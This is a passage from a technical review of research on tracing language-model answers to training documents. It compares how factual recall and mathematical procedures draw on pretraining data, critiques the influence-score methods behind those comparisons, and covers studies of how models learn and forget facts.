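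The correlations show that slope answers share influential documents, but not how much of the sharing comes from the method and how much from the usual way of writing it out. The controls don't fully settle this, because they imitate the questions but not the solutions. A real slope answer uses a formula, substitutes the coordinates and divides. Most of its tokens are the same whatever the points are, and those tokens contribute to the score. The control answer about the slope of -22 has no such working. A stricter control would keep the layout of a worked solution but remove the calculation.

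### The influence of individual documents

Ruis and colleagues also ranked the documents that made an answer more probable and added up their influence per nat from the top down. At any point in the ranking, the total was higher for most factual questions than for the mathematical ones. The documents that made answers less probable showed the same pattern.

The totals also varied much more from one factual question to another, and for a few facts they were lower than for the mathematical questions. The researchers attribute this to luck in the sampling. If only a few documents are very relevant to a fact, the sample may include several of them or none. But if thousands of documents help with slopes, any large sample will contain a similar mix.

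Two documents illustrate the contrast. A pest control company's web page explains that the larvae of house flies "are called maggots". It ranked sixth for the larger model's answer to a question about the name of those larvae, and was not in the top ten for any other question. The document with "5 - 3 = 2" that was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums was a practice sheet on the order of operations, with a series of worked problems involving brackets, powers, multiplication and division.

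Both differences were greater for the larger model. Its factual questions were more obscure, which could have made relevant documents rarer and the totals more variable. Ruis and colleagues checked this by plotting only the questions both models had answered. The larger model's totals were still higher and more variable, so obscurity does not explain the whole effect.

The two models mostly ranked different documents highly. Across the 36 questions that both answered, the correlation between their scores averaged 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, where both gave exactly the same answer. Ruis and colleagues connect this to the earlier finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. The low correlation could also mean that the scores depend heavily on details of each network or on errors in the estimates. In either case, a high rank for one model doesn't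 show that a document is the source of a fact for every model with the same training data.

### Where the answers turned up

The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample. They searched for keywords in the top 100 and read the matches. They also used Command R+, a larger Cohere model, to search all 500, and checked its results by hand. For mathematical questions, they accepted an answer spread over several documents, such as "7 - 4 = 3" in one and "3 * 7 = 21" in another.

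| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with an answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with an answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Appearances of factual answers | 30 | 15 |
| Appearances of mathematical answers | 2 | 0 |

(The 7.4% is hard to reconcile with the count of two, because two out of 40 is 5%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

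For the question about Everest's height, the top document was a list of trivia questions with answers, and the height was the answer to the fifth question. The answer also appeared in a Portuguese news item about a 19-year-old climber. Ruis and colleagues found factual answers in other languages 8 times for the smaller model and 4 times for the larger one. They probably missed others, since they found these only when a keyword happened to match.

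The figure of 55% corresponds to 22 questions, but the smaller model answered only 20 correctly. So at least two of the questions it got wrong must have had the right answer among their most influential documents.

Ruis and colleagues also searched a random part of the 5 million documents, to check whether the sample contained the mathematical answers that were nearly absent from the top 500. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents outside the top 500 that gave the result of one of the steps. For example, a page about a number puzzle, which includes "4+5=9" in a long list of sums, ranked 2,140th for (5 + 4) * 2. For one question they found both steps, in documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The second document was among those that made the model's answer less likely.

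This is good evidence that the smaller model wasn't just combining stored sums, at least for some of the arithmetic. The evidence for slopes and equations is much weaker. Across those two tasks, the wider search found documents outside the top 500 for only three steps. Slope questions use larger and more varied numbers, so their exact calculations seldom appear anywhere. The models could solve these problems without an obvious copy of the answer in the sample, but this doesn't show that they wouldn't have used one if it had been there.

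Ruis and colleagues raise a more general version of this objection themselves. The models may depend on particular documents for mathematics, but ones so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens misses them. Mathematical documents would then appear to have weak influence only because the sample left out the influential ones.

They think this unlikely for several reasons. The influential documents they did find were relevant to the questions, and the sample contained the results of many arithmetic steps, but these were not influential. Scores were correlated for similar problems but mostly not for the control questions. It would also be strange for a model to need rare documents for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, which are among the most common calculations in any large collection of text.

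I think the last reason is the most convincing for arithmetic. The correlations are a weaker reply because they show only that the sampled documents have shared effects, and a rare document outside the sample could still have a large effect of its own. The argument from common calculations would not apply to harder mathematics, where a problem may have only a few published solutions.

### Slope formulas, code and StackExchange

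For slope questions, Ruis and colleagues often found documents among the top 100 that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. Such documents appeared for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

One of these documents is a short JavaScript function. It takes the coordinates of two points and checks whether the line through them is vertical, and so has no slope. If not, it divides the difference in y by the difference in x, finds where the line crosses the vertical axis, and returns the equation of the line. Another document is a multiple-choice question that asks for the slope in terms of two general points and gives the formula as the correct answer. Neither contains the numbers in any of the test questions.

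The researchers found 7 documents with code for the slope and 13 with equations. The smaller model's top-100 lists contained 18 of these 20 documents, which appeared 38 times in total. The larger model's lists contained only 8, but these appeared 51 times, or about six times each. A small number of explanations therefore influenced answers to many questions, especially in the larger model. One clear statement of the formula applies to every line, so "many examples" may be a poor description of this case.

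The results for the other tasks were less clear. Ruis and colleagues had Command R+ label how the top 500 documents related to each question, using a fixed list. For arithmetic, it applied the label for similar operations on much larger or smaller numbers 4,691 times, and the one for similar operations on similar numbers 2,246 times. For linear equations, it applied labels for equations without solutions 13,434 times, but the label for mathematics that solves such an equation only 2,415 times. The top documents for the equations seem to relate more to the subject than to the method, which fits the doubtful correlations for that task. However, the labels are a rough guide. The researchers had to discard one for step-by-step reasoning because Command R+ applied it to almost every document.

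The influential documents came disproportionately from certain parts of the pretraining data. StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer websites, many of them about programming and other technical subjects. Among the top 50 documents for the mathematical questions, it was 50 times as common as in the whole sample for the smaller model and 62 times as common for the larger one. Other code was about twice as common as expected over much of the upper ranking. For factual questions, Wikipedia was 5 to 6 times as common among the top 50 as in the whole sample.

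Ruis and colleagues conclude from this that code is important for mathematical reasoning. Two of their other results suggest a more limited conclusion. Code and StackExchange were also unusually common at the top of the ranking for the control questions, which required no calculation. They were just as prominent at the bottom, among the documents that made the correct style of answer less likely. Code clearly has a strong effect on how these models write answers with numbers and steps. The researchers ask which properties of code matter and why, which leaves open whether code also teaches the models to calculate.

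### Why one fact does not mean one document

The results so far broadly fit the idea that facts come from a few specific documents and mathematical methods from many, but the distribution of influence within each ranking does not. If a fact came from a few documents, those documents should account for an especially large share of the total influence. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a larger share on mathematical questions than on factual ones.

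Near the top of each ranking, influence followed a power law, which means that the score at rank r was roughly proportional to

r^(-s)

A larger s means that influence falls more steeply down the ranking, so the top documents account for more of the total. If this pattern held all the way down, the top 0.01% of documents would account for about 1% of the influence at an illustrative s of 0.5, and 2.5% at 0.6. The top documents' share can be higher for mathematics even though each document has less influence there. For the larger model, Ruis and colleagues found slightly steeper curves for mathematics than for facts. For the smaller model, they found a similar difference when they counted only the mathematical questions it had answered correctly, but no difference when they included all of them.

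They suggest that models memorise facts through repetition, which would explain the flatter curves for facts. As support, they point out that factual answers often appeared several times among the top 500 documents. A method might need fewer documents if some explain it particularly well.

The counts support this only modestly. The smaller model had 30 appearances for 22 questions, so at least 14 of those questions had just one. The larger model had 15 appearances for 12 questions, so at least 9 had just one. Everest, with four answers in the top ten, was not typical.

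Yet the sample makes repetition look rarer than it was. If pretraining used one trillion tokens, the sample would include about one document in 400, so a fact stated in only one document would have a 1 in 400 chance of appearing in it. About 277 documents would have to state the fact for it to have an even chance. If most of the answers had only one source, the researchers would have been extremely unlikely to find the answers to 12 or 22 out of 40 questions. The real corpus may have been larger or smaller, but the same reasoning holds as long as the sample was a small part of it. Nearly all of the facts that the researchers traced to a document must have been in many others too.

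The unexpected concentration could also be an error. Ruis and colleagues note that the top document for the mathematical question with the steepest curve was completely unrelated to the question. A few accidental high scores like this would make a curve steeper without reflecting how the model learned. Documents at the bottom of the ranking are also a problem because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, many documents may raise or lower an answer's probability almost at random. Counting only the positive scores then inflates the total and makes the top documents look less important than they are. If this affects facts more than mathematics, it could produce the difference on its own.

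I would therefore put little weight on the claim that mathematical influence is more concentrated. The study also does not support the claim that each fact comes from a single document. It shows that different facts mostly depend on different documents, and that these documents often state the answer. It was very unlikely to detect a fact that came from a single document, because its sample would almost certainly have missed that document.

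### The retraining check and the missing fine-tuning data

All of these comparisons rely on estimates of influence, which Ruis and colleagues checked only on fine-tuning data. Besides the small test with GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, they ran two experiments on a model with 7 billion weights. In the first, they fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples from DROP, a set of questions about short passages, some of which require subtraction or counting. They then removed the 2,000 examples with the highest influence scores and repeated the fine-tuning from the original model. Over five runs, average accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after they removed 2,000 examples at random. When they instead chose which examples to remove by the simpler product of gradients, accuracy was 43%.

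The second experiment used 10,000 examples from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. Removing the 2,500 most influential examples left accuracy at 74%, while removing 2,500 at random left it at 81%. The results varied a lot from run to run. Even so, both experiments show that the scores can be used to find examples that affect whether a model answers correctly, not only the probability of a particular wording.

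The two tests are much weaker evidence about the contrast between facts and methods. In both, the passage is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall a fact from its weights. The researchers removed a quarter of the examples at once, whereas their main results concern the influence of individual documents. The model also sees its fine-tuning examples shortly before the test, without a trillion tokens of other text in between. A closer but very expensive check would be to remove the documents about slopes from part of the pretraining data, train again, and compare the damage with that from removing documents about particular facts.

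Ruis and colleagues defend leaving the fine-tuning data out of their search by citing earlier research which found that supervised fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. That defence is reasonable for the ability to subtract but weaker for the layout of the answers, such as the habit of opening with "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A model could easily have learned this from worked solutions in its fine-tuning data, and the layout affects the correlations.

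The omission would matter more for models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, describe this as central to improving language models on complex reasoning tasks. They also say that researchers mostly study it separately from pretraining, and that vast, uncontrolled pretraining corpora make it hard to tell which stage a behaviour comes from. The Command R models in the comparison had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and the problems they were given were simple sums, slopes and equations. A model that has practised thousands of harder problems may have learned part of its method from its own successful attempts, which are not in the pretraining data.

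## How far can the scores be trusted?

An attribution method can make large errors and still support a fair comparison of facts and mathematics, provided the errors affect both equally. Uneven errors could create a difference that isn't real, for example if the method gives similar scores to any two answers with the same layout. They could also hide a real difference, for example if the method misses the documents behind a well-known fact.

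### Answer format

Layout may have affected the scores, because the slope answers in the study by Ruis and colleagues followed almost the same template each time and the factual answers did not. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated layout from content by using several answer formats for the same questions.

The researchers used five benchmarks covering general knowledge (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and the output of computer programs (CRUXEval). They wrote each one in seven formats, which fall into three classes: two-way judgments (True/False and Yes/No), four-way choices (with four styles of label) and structured text (JSON). They could then compare GSM8K with lettered options to TriviaQA with lettered options, or to GSM8K with answers in JSON.

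For 64 examples from each of the 35 combinations, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. To compare two combinations, they averaged the cosine between gradients from one and gradients from the other. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Noise in individual gradients pulls this average towards zero, so they divided it by the square root of the product of the average cosines within each combination. If the average within each combination was 0.1, an average of 0.04 between them would become 0.4.

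The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same class of format, and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different classes. This pattern held for eight models from four families, and from early pretraining to the end of fine-tuning. By this measure, a mathematics problem with a lettered answer is more similar to a trivia question with a lettered answer than to the same problem answered in JSON.

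This effect would hide much of the difference between facts and mathematics if every question were multiple choice. It would create a difference if the mathematical answers shared a template and the factual ones varied, because the mathematical questions would then appear to draw on the same documents regardless of what the model had learned about mathematics.

The result doesn't transfer directly to the study by Ruis and colleagues, though. Kim and colleagues tested raw gradient similarity between fine-tuning examples, and they note that this differs from the influence of pretraining documents on a model's answers. EK-FAC also divides by the curvature, which should shrink the contribution of a layout that thousands of documents share, because such a layout probably corresponds to directions of high curvature. The factual answers that Ruis and colleagues studied also shared a loose format,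 a short statement, yet their scores hardly correlated.

However, the slope template is much stricter than a loose format, and none of the seven formats was a worked solution. Researchers could use the same design to ask for each slope as a worked solution, as a letter and in JSON, and check whether the scores for one slope still correlate across the formats.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how format affects LESS, a method in practical use that selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. LESS chose from a pool of about 270,000 examples. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in its selections for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in its selections for a set of reasoning tasks as in the pool, or 1.7 times under a different way of labelling them.

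These selections may be correct. The researchers acknowledge that examples in the right format often improve test scores. Similarly, a page that teaches the layout of a slope calculation can make a slope answer more probable. The score may measure this influence correctly, and the error may come only from concluding that the page taught the model to calculate.

### Facts with known sources

Nobody has a complete list of the documents that taught a model the height of Everest, so researchers can't easily tell whether an attribution method has found them. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. In their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), a made-up function always returns the same made-up value, and both names are tokens new to the model. Another language model wrote the training documents, in styles such as tutorials and reference pages.

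They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 50 of these facts, using 1 to 50 differently worded documents per fact. They then asked the model for the values in a phrasing that no document used. They scored each method by its recall, the fraction of a fact's N documents that appeared among the method's N highest-ranked documents. A perfect method has a recall of 1, and a random ranking has 0.02.

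| Documents per fact | Passes over each document | TRAK recall | EK-FAC recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

TRAK, the method that compresses gradients with a random matrix, failed almost completely when a fact had many sources. EK-FAC did better but still missed more than half of the sources when there were 50. Compression explains part of TRAK's failure. When it kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 as the number of sources grew.

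Redundancy and the number of passes change together in the table. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so models with more documents per fact made fewer passes over each document. After 200 passes, a model has nearly memorised a whole page. After four, it may predict the function's value well but still predict the surrounding prose poorly, which would give the prose larger gradients than the value. Some of the fall in recall may therefore come from fewer passes. Pretraining is closer to 4 passes than to 200.

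This weakness could bias the comparison between facts and mathematics in either direction. The facts that Ruis and colleagues traced must each have appeared in many documents, so their tracing method probably missed some of those documents and made the facts look less traceable than they were. But a mathematical method such as subtraction has far more supporting documents than most facts, so if recall keeps falling as the number of sources grows, it would be even lower for mathematics.

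If 10,000 documents state the same fact, even a perfectly accurate method would give each one a very low score. Some of the gap between facts and mathematics could therefore come from how often each appears in the training data, rather than from a difference between recall and calculation.

### Constants and rules

CATT has another task that is closer to a procedure. Each rule assigns one kind of object to the "Cedar" or "Birch" queue according to a single property. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to Birch and all others go to Cedar, whether or not they are torn, heavy or locked. A training document states the rule and gives eight worked cases. The test questions use a new word for the object, such as "valise", and combinations of properties that the documents don't contain, so the model has to apply the rule.

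Yu and colleagues came close to a matched comparison of a fact with a small method, using the same base model, one-token answers, documents of similar length and known numbers of sources. EK-FAC's average recall over the settings with 5, 10, 30 and 50 documents was 0.56 for the constant functions and 0.19 for the rules.

Each rule in that experiment came from a small, known set of documents, but EK-FAC failed to find most of them. From the scores alone, one could conclude that the rules had no specific sources. An attribution method that is worse at tracing rules than facts can therefore create part of the expected contrast between mathematical methods and factual answers.

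The two tasks differ in other ways, though. Each function has its own answer token, while all 50 rules share two answers, so a document about fruit also teaches the model to answer a question about luggage with "Cedar" or "Birch". Some documents counted as errors may therefore have influenced the answer. The models also learned the rules less well, averaging 76 to 96% accuracy in these settings, compared with 100% for the functions.

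Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of format on EK-FAC by adding distractors to the function documents. These are single lines that copy the wording of the test question and end in the correct value but name a different function. Average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06. Much of the drop came from length, because the usual score averages over a document's tokens, which favours a 12-token distractor over a page of about 250. When the researchers added up the token scores instead, recall was 0.44. A distractor may also have some real influence, since it teaches the model to produce that value after those words.

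BM25, a standard search method that only matches words, had perfect recall for both functions and rules when there were no distractors. This is partly an artefact of the benchmark, whose questions share rare words with the right documents. A question about a library's opening date also shares rare words with the page that answers it, but the numbers in a slope problem do little to identify a page that explains slopes.

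### Scoring the tokens that matter

Yu and colleagues propose two changes to the scores. The first is the negative log-odds loss, which removes the factor 1 - p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. This factor shrinks the gradients of text the model has already learned. With the usual loss, an incidental word that the model predicts at 30% gets 70 times the weight of a function value that it predicts at 99%. With the new loss, the length of the gradient at the network's output stays between about 1 and 1.41, however confident the model is.

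The method also scores each token separately and averages only the ten highest scores in a document, which keeps a few important tokens from being outweighed by hundreds of irrelevant ones. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per function, the plain product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Averaging the top ten tokens alone raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes gave perfect recall.

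The two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the tasks. For EK-FAC, it rose from 0.59 to 1.00 for functions and from 0.19 to 0.55 for rules. Rules were still much harder to trace, so the usual loss doesn't explain the whole gap between constants and rules. In CATT, researchers can also tune how many tokens to keep because they know the right documents, which they don't in a real corpus.

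Ruis and colleagues used the usual loss, which could have scored documents too low when they contained a familiar date or an equation such as "3 * 7 = 21". Without rescoring their documents, it is hard to say whether this affected the results for facts or for mathematics more.

### What happened after retraining

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, but those may not be the documents the answer depends on. Yu and colleagues therefore retrained a model on FTRACE-TREX, a collection of about 1.56 million training examples made by masking parts of sentences. Annotations record which examples state which fact.

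The researchers fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, and selected 50 facts that it got right only after fine-tuning. The annotations list 11,522 examples for these facts, about 230 each. For every attribution method, the researchers removed the same number of examples, choosing those that ranked highest for the 50 facts, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. They used eight random seeds for the gradient methods and three for BM25 and the annotated examples.

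| Examples removed | Annotated examples among them | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts of the same kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| Chosen by TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC with log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 14 |

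Removing every annotated source caused a drop of only 9 points. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected caused a drop of 30, although they included only about one in six of the annotated sources. This is strong evidence in favour of the scores, because they identified examples that mattered to the answers and that a search for the facts would mostly have missed.

It is less clear what those examples taught. Removing them also made the model worse at other facts of the same kinds, such as other people's birthplaces if one of the 50 facts was a birthplace. The damage wasn't general, because results on other kinds of facts changed by at most 4 points. Yu and colleagues say that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the usual pattern of answers for a kind of fact.

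The annotated examples had a small effect, possibly because the annotations are incomplete or because mT5-small had partly learned the facts in pretraining, even though its first answer was wrong. In any case, factual recall here depended on shared patterns as well as on statements of the individual fact. A pattern for answering questions about birthplaces applies to thousands of people, much as a slope formula applies to thousands of lines.

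Changing the random seed alone also had a large effect. When Yu and colleagues retrained with new seeds and removed no examples, the models answered only about 86% of the 50 facts, losing about seven. The researchers measured the effect of each removal against these retrained models. Had they used the original model instead, they would have attributed all seven losses to the removed examples.

An error of this kind could make facts look more fragile than mathematics. A new seed is most likely to change answers that a model only just gets right. Ruis and colleagues chose types of mathematics that their models did reliably, and facts that the models got wrong half the time. A retraining test on those questions would need many seeds or a way to remove the randomness. The pretraining experiment in *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) removes it by keeping paired runs bit-for-bit identical until step 200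 of 9,536, when one row of one batch receives a different 194-token passage.

### Comparing unlike questions

Factual and mathematical questions differ in ways unrelated to how a model answers them, such as length. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) looks for a difference between reasoning and factual recall in the activations of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and doesn't trace training data. Its initial test compared mathematics problems from MATH-500 with factual questions from PopQA. A classifier given only the number of tokens in each prompt told the two sets apart with an accuracy of about 0.965.

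Matching the questions by length reduced the surface differences between the groups but left large ones in vocabulary. Strict pairing left only 20 examples, so Nabi added two more datasets and matched the overall distribution of lengths, which gave 400. The length classifier's accuracy fell to about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but a classifier using only which words appeared in the questions still scored 0.96. The model's activations separated the groups almost perfectly, at 0.9975, but because vocabulary alone separated them nearly as well, this score is weak evidence that the model used different processes.

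An answer's length can also affect its influence scores. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's information content, which corrects the size of the scores but not the correlations between different questions' scores. Dividing every score in a list by the same number doesn't change the list's correlation with any other list.

An invented example shows how length could raise a correlation. Suppose each token of an answer adds two parts to a document's score. One part is the same for every token of both answers and has a variance of 1 across documents. The other is independent noise with a variance of 20. For two answers of n tokens each, the shared parts add up to a variance of n² and the noise to 20n, so the correlation between their scores is

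n²/(n² + 20n) = n/(n + 20)

This is 0.2 for 5-token answers and 0.75 for 60-token answers. The overlap per token is the same, but the noise averages out in the longer answers.

Step-by-step solutions are longer than most factual answers, so length could explain some of the difference in correlations that Ruis and colleagues found. But questions about different kinds of mathematics also had long answers, and their scores mostly didn't correlate, so length can't be the whole explanation and only amplifies an overlap that already exists.

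A matched comparison would have to give the factual and mathematical answers the same length and layout. Researchers could use factual questions that need two look-ups. A model could name the highest mountain in a country on one line and give its height on the next, just as it does one calculation per line for (7 - 4) * 7. Researchers could also ask for only the final number in both cases, to see whether the contrast remains when the model shows no working.

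The factual questions should be as similar to one another as the mathematical questions are. Ruis and colleagues compared 20 questions about slopes with factual questions about subjects as different as mountains and fly larvae. The FTRACE-TREX results suggest that facts of one kind share influential examples, so 20 questions about the heights of mountains would be a fairer comparison. If the scores for those questions correlated as strongly as the slope scores did, the sharing of influential examples wouldn't be specific to procedures.

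The factual and mathematical questions should also be matched on the model's accuracy and confidence, and on the number of training documents that support each answer. That number is almost impossible to control in a web corpus, because nobody can count the pages that help a model subtract. Researchers can control it by inventing facts and rules, but so far they have done this only for fine-tuning on a few thousand artificial documents at most.

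### Single documents and regions of the corpus

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, consider the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they average them over large groups. They sorted web pages from Olmo 3's training data into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as "Social Life, Q&A Forum". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method.

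If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the typical error 100 times smaller, but it doesn't reduce a systematic error. A method that scores short documents or a particular layout too highly would still score the bins containing such documents too highly.

The researchers calculated the average influence of each of the 576 bins on four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge, one of the social sciences and the other of science and mathematics. The influence profiles for ARC-Challenge and the two parts of MMLU had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another, while the profile for SocialIQA had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any of them. Science reasoning therefore drew on much the same kinds of text as factual knowledge, and only social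 reasoning differed. These results don't support a general divide between reasoning and knowledge, although none of the four benchmarks consists mainly of calculations.

As a partial check, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses what it learned from chosen documents. They compared the damage from unlearning high-scoring documents with the damage from unlearning random documents on the same topic. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), gives the median differences. On SocialIQA, unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. The difference was about 0.2 points for each part of MMLU, with confidence intervals that include zero. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents did slightly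 more damage. The scores clearly passed this check only on SocialIQA, which tests neither factual recall nor mathematics.

The bins also leave out Wikipedia, scientific papers and the dedicated code and mathematics collections, because the topics and formats were designed for web pages. These include the sources that matter most to the contrast between facts and mathematics. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, Wikipedia was unusually common among the top documents for facts, as was code among those for mathematics.

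Even with those sources included, an average over a bin couldn't show whether an answer came from one document or many. An average influence of 0.001 over 10,000 documents could mean that each document contributed 0.001, or that one contributed 10 and the rest nothing.

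## How many times must a model see a fact?

Influence scores trace an answer back to documents already in the training data. To test whether one document is enough to teach a fact, researchers can instead invent a fact, insert it into the training data and measure the probability of the answer after every training step. Each time the model sees the fact counts as one exposure.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built TrackStar, did this with OLMo, an early model in the series that led to Olmo 3, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. Then they resumed OLMo's pretraining from saved checkpoints, on its original data, and replaced a small part of some batches with the new passages. Each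 batch held 2,048 sequences, or about 4 million tokens.

The model saw 40 of the passages ten times each, in identical copies 100 steps apart. It saw another 40 on the same schedule but in a new paraphrase each time, and the last 40 only once. For each passage, the researchers wrote 15 unfinished sentences and recorded the log-probability of the right ending at every step. Five of the sentences came straight from the passage, five reworded it, and five required combining several statements from the passage.

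The log-probability jumps within a few steps of an exposure, then falls, quickly at first and more slowly later. The next exposure raises it again before the earlier gain is completely lost, so it rises overall across the ten exposures. After the last one, it slowly declines.

A single exposure produced a clear jump in log-probability, and the first exposure to a passage had the largest effect. But a higher log-probability doesn't mean the model will give the right answer. If the probability of a name rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log-probability rises by 6.9, but the model will still almost always write something else. Chang and colleagues didn't test what the models would write, so their results show that one exposure has an effect but don't establish that it is enough for a model to answer correctly.

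The jumps were largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined several statements. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases on all three kinds of test, but those gains faded faster, and the two groups had reached similar levels 2,000 steps after the start. The model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. A checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion.

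### How fast the gain fades

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated R, the fraction of the total gain that remains t steps after the final peak. It fell by about the same amount each time t grew tenfold:

R(t₂) - R(t₁) = -a log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

(The base must be 10 for the published slopes and end points to agree.) These are the values of a for the larger model, starting from its checkpoint at 500 billion tokens:

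| Test | Identical copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combination of statements | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A value of 0.25 means that the model loses a quarter of the original gain with every tenfold increase in time. When the model has seen identical copies of the passage, the fitted line predicts that the gain on sentences from it falls to about 60% of its original size after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and zero after 25,000, or about 105 billion tokens. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the researchers followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the exposures ended.

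Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". If a fact comes up less often than that, the model loses what it gained from one exposure before the next. They suggest that models fail on obscure facts because the exposures are too far apart, which would mean that spacing matters more than the total number of exposures.

A rough calculation shows how. Suppose every exposure adds the same jump, and each jump fades along the fitted line independently of the others. If N exposures fall in each stretch of 25,000 steps, the gain still present just before the next exposure is

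0.25 × [log₁₀(N/1) + log₁₀(N/2) + ... + log₁₀(N/N)]

| Exposures per 25,000 steps | Gain still present, in jumps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10.5 |

Training for longer at the same spacing wouldn't raise these levels, because the oldest jumps would fade as new ones arrived. The calculation gives only a rough sense of scale, since the first exposure has a larger effect than later ones and Chang and colleagues fitted the line to the total gain from ten exposures. If Olmo 3 forgot at the same rate as OLMo, a fact spread evenly over the 5.9 trillion tokens of its pretraining would need more than about 56 exposures for any of the gain from one exposure to last until the next.

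Forgetting also depends on batch size and learning rate. With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, probably because the passage made up more of its batch, but the gain disappeared after dozens of times fewer tokens. Batch size alone explains part of that difference, because if forgetting took the same number of steps, it would take one-sixteenth as many tokens. The gain from identical copies faded more slowly at the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, where the learning rate was low, but this advantage vanished when the researchers used the same rate for all the checkpoints.

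Natural text doesn't follow such a regular schedule. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on English Wikipedia and labelled every mention of a person, place or other entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". They could then identify the training steps when a model had seen the subject of a question together with the answer. They tested a model with 1 billion weights every 20,000 steps and counted the facts it had gained or lost since the previous test.

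The model learned common facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot common ones more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and learned 8% of those whose subject and answer appeared together in only 1 to 10. It learned the largest share of facts in the final 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. This fits the slower forgetting that Chang and colleagues saw at low learning rates.

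These figures are evidence against a strict minimum number of exposures, although some of the gains on rare facts may come from good guesses. A passage can also mention both Everest and a number of feet without giving Everest's height. For common facts, Gottesman and colleagues found that correct answers were associated with a higher proportion of training steps that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or a description. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that models learn more from some exposures than from others.

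### The plateau before the first fact

A model that has seen very little text may learn almost nothing about a person from its early exposures. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) studied this with artificial biographies, a method they adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of residence. A program wrote each biography by choosing one sentence pattern per attribute, filling in the details and shuffling the sentences.

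The variation in wording is essential. If a person had only one fixed biography, the same words would always come before the birthplace, and a model could learn to continue that sequence without linking the birthplace to the name. It would then fail when asked for the birthplace directly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model needs enough variation in the text to learn the fact itself and not just the wording. Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography, and they tested the model on each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person.

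They trained a network with 44 million weights from scratch and tracked its loss on the attributes. The loss went through three phases. First, it fell as the network quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common in the population. It then stayed level for a long time, at about the lowest value possible using only these overall frequencies. The network began to learn where each person was born only after this plateau.

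The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Each person appears half as often when the population doubles, so the network needed roughly the same number of exposures per person before it could leave the plateau. One statistical explanation that Zucchet and colleagues consider is that the network has to see several biographies of a person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person.

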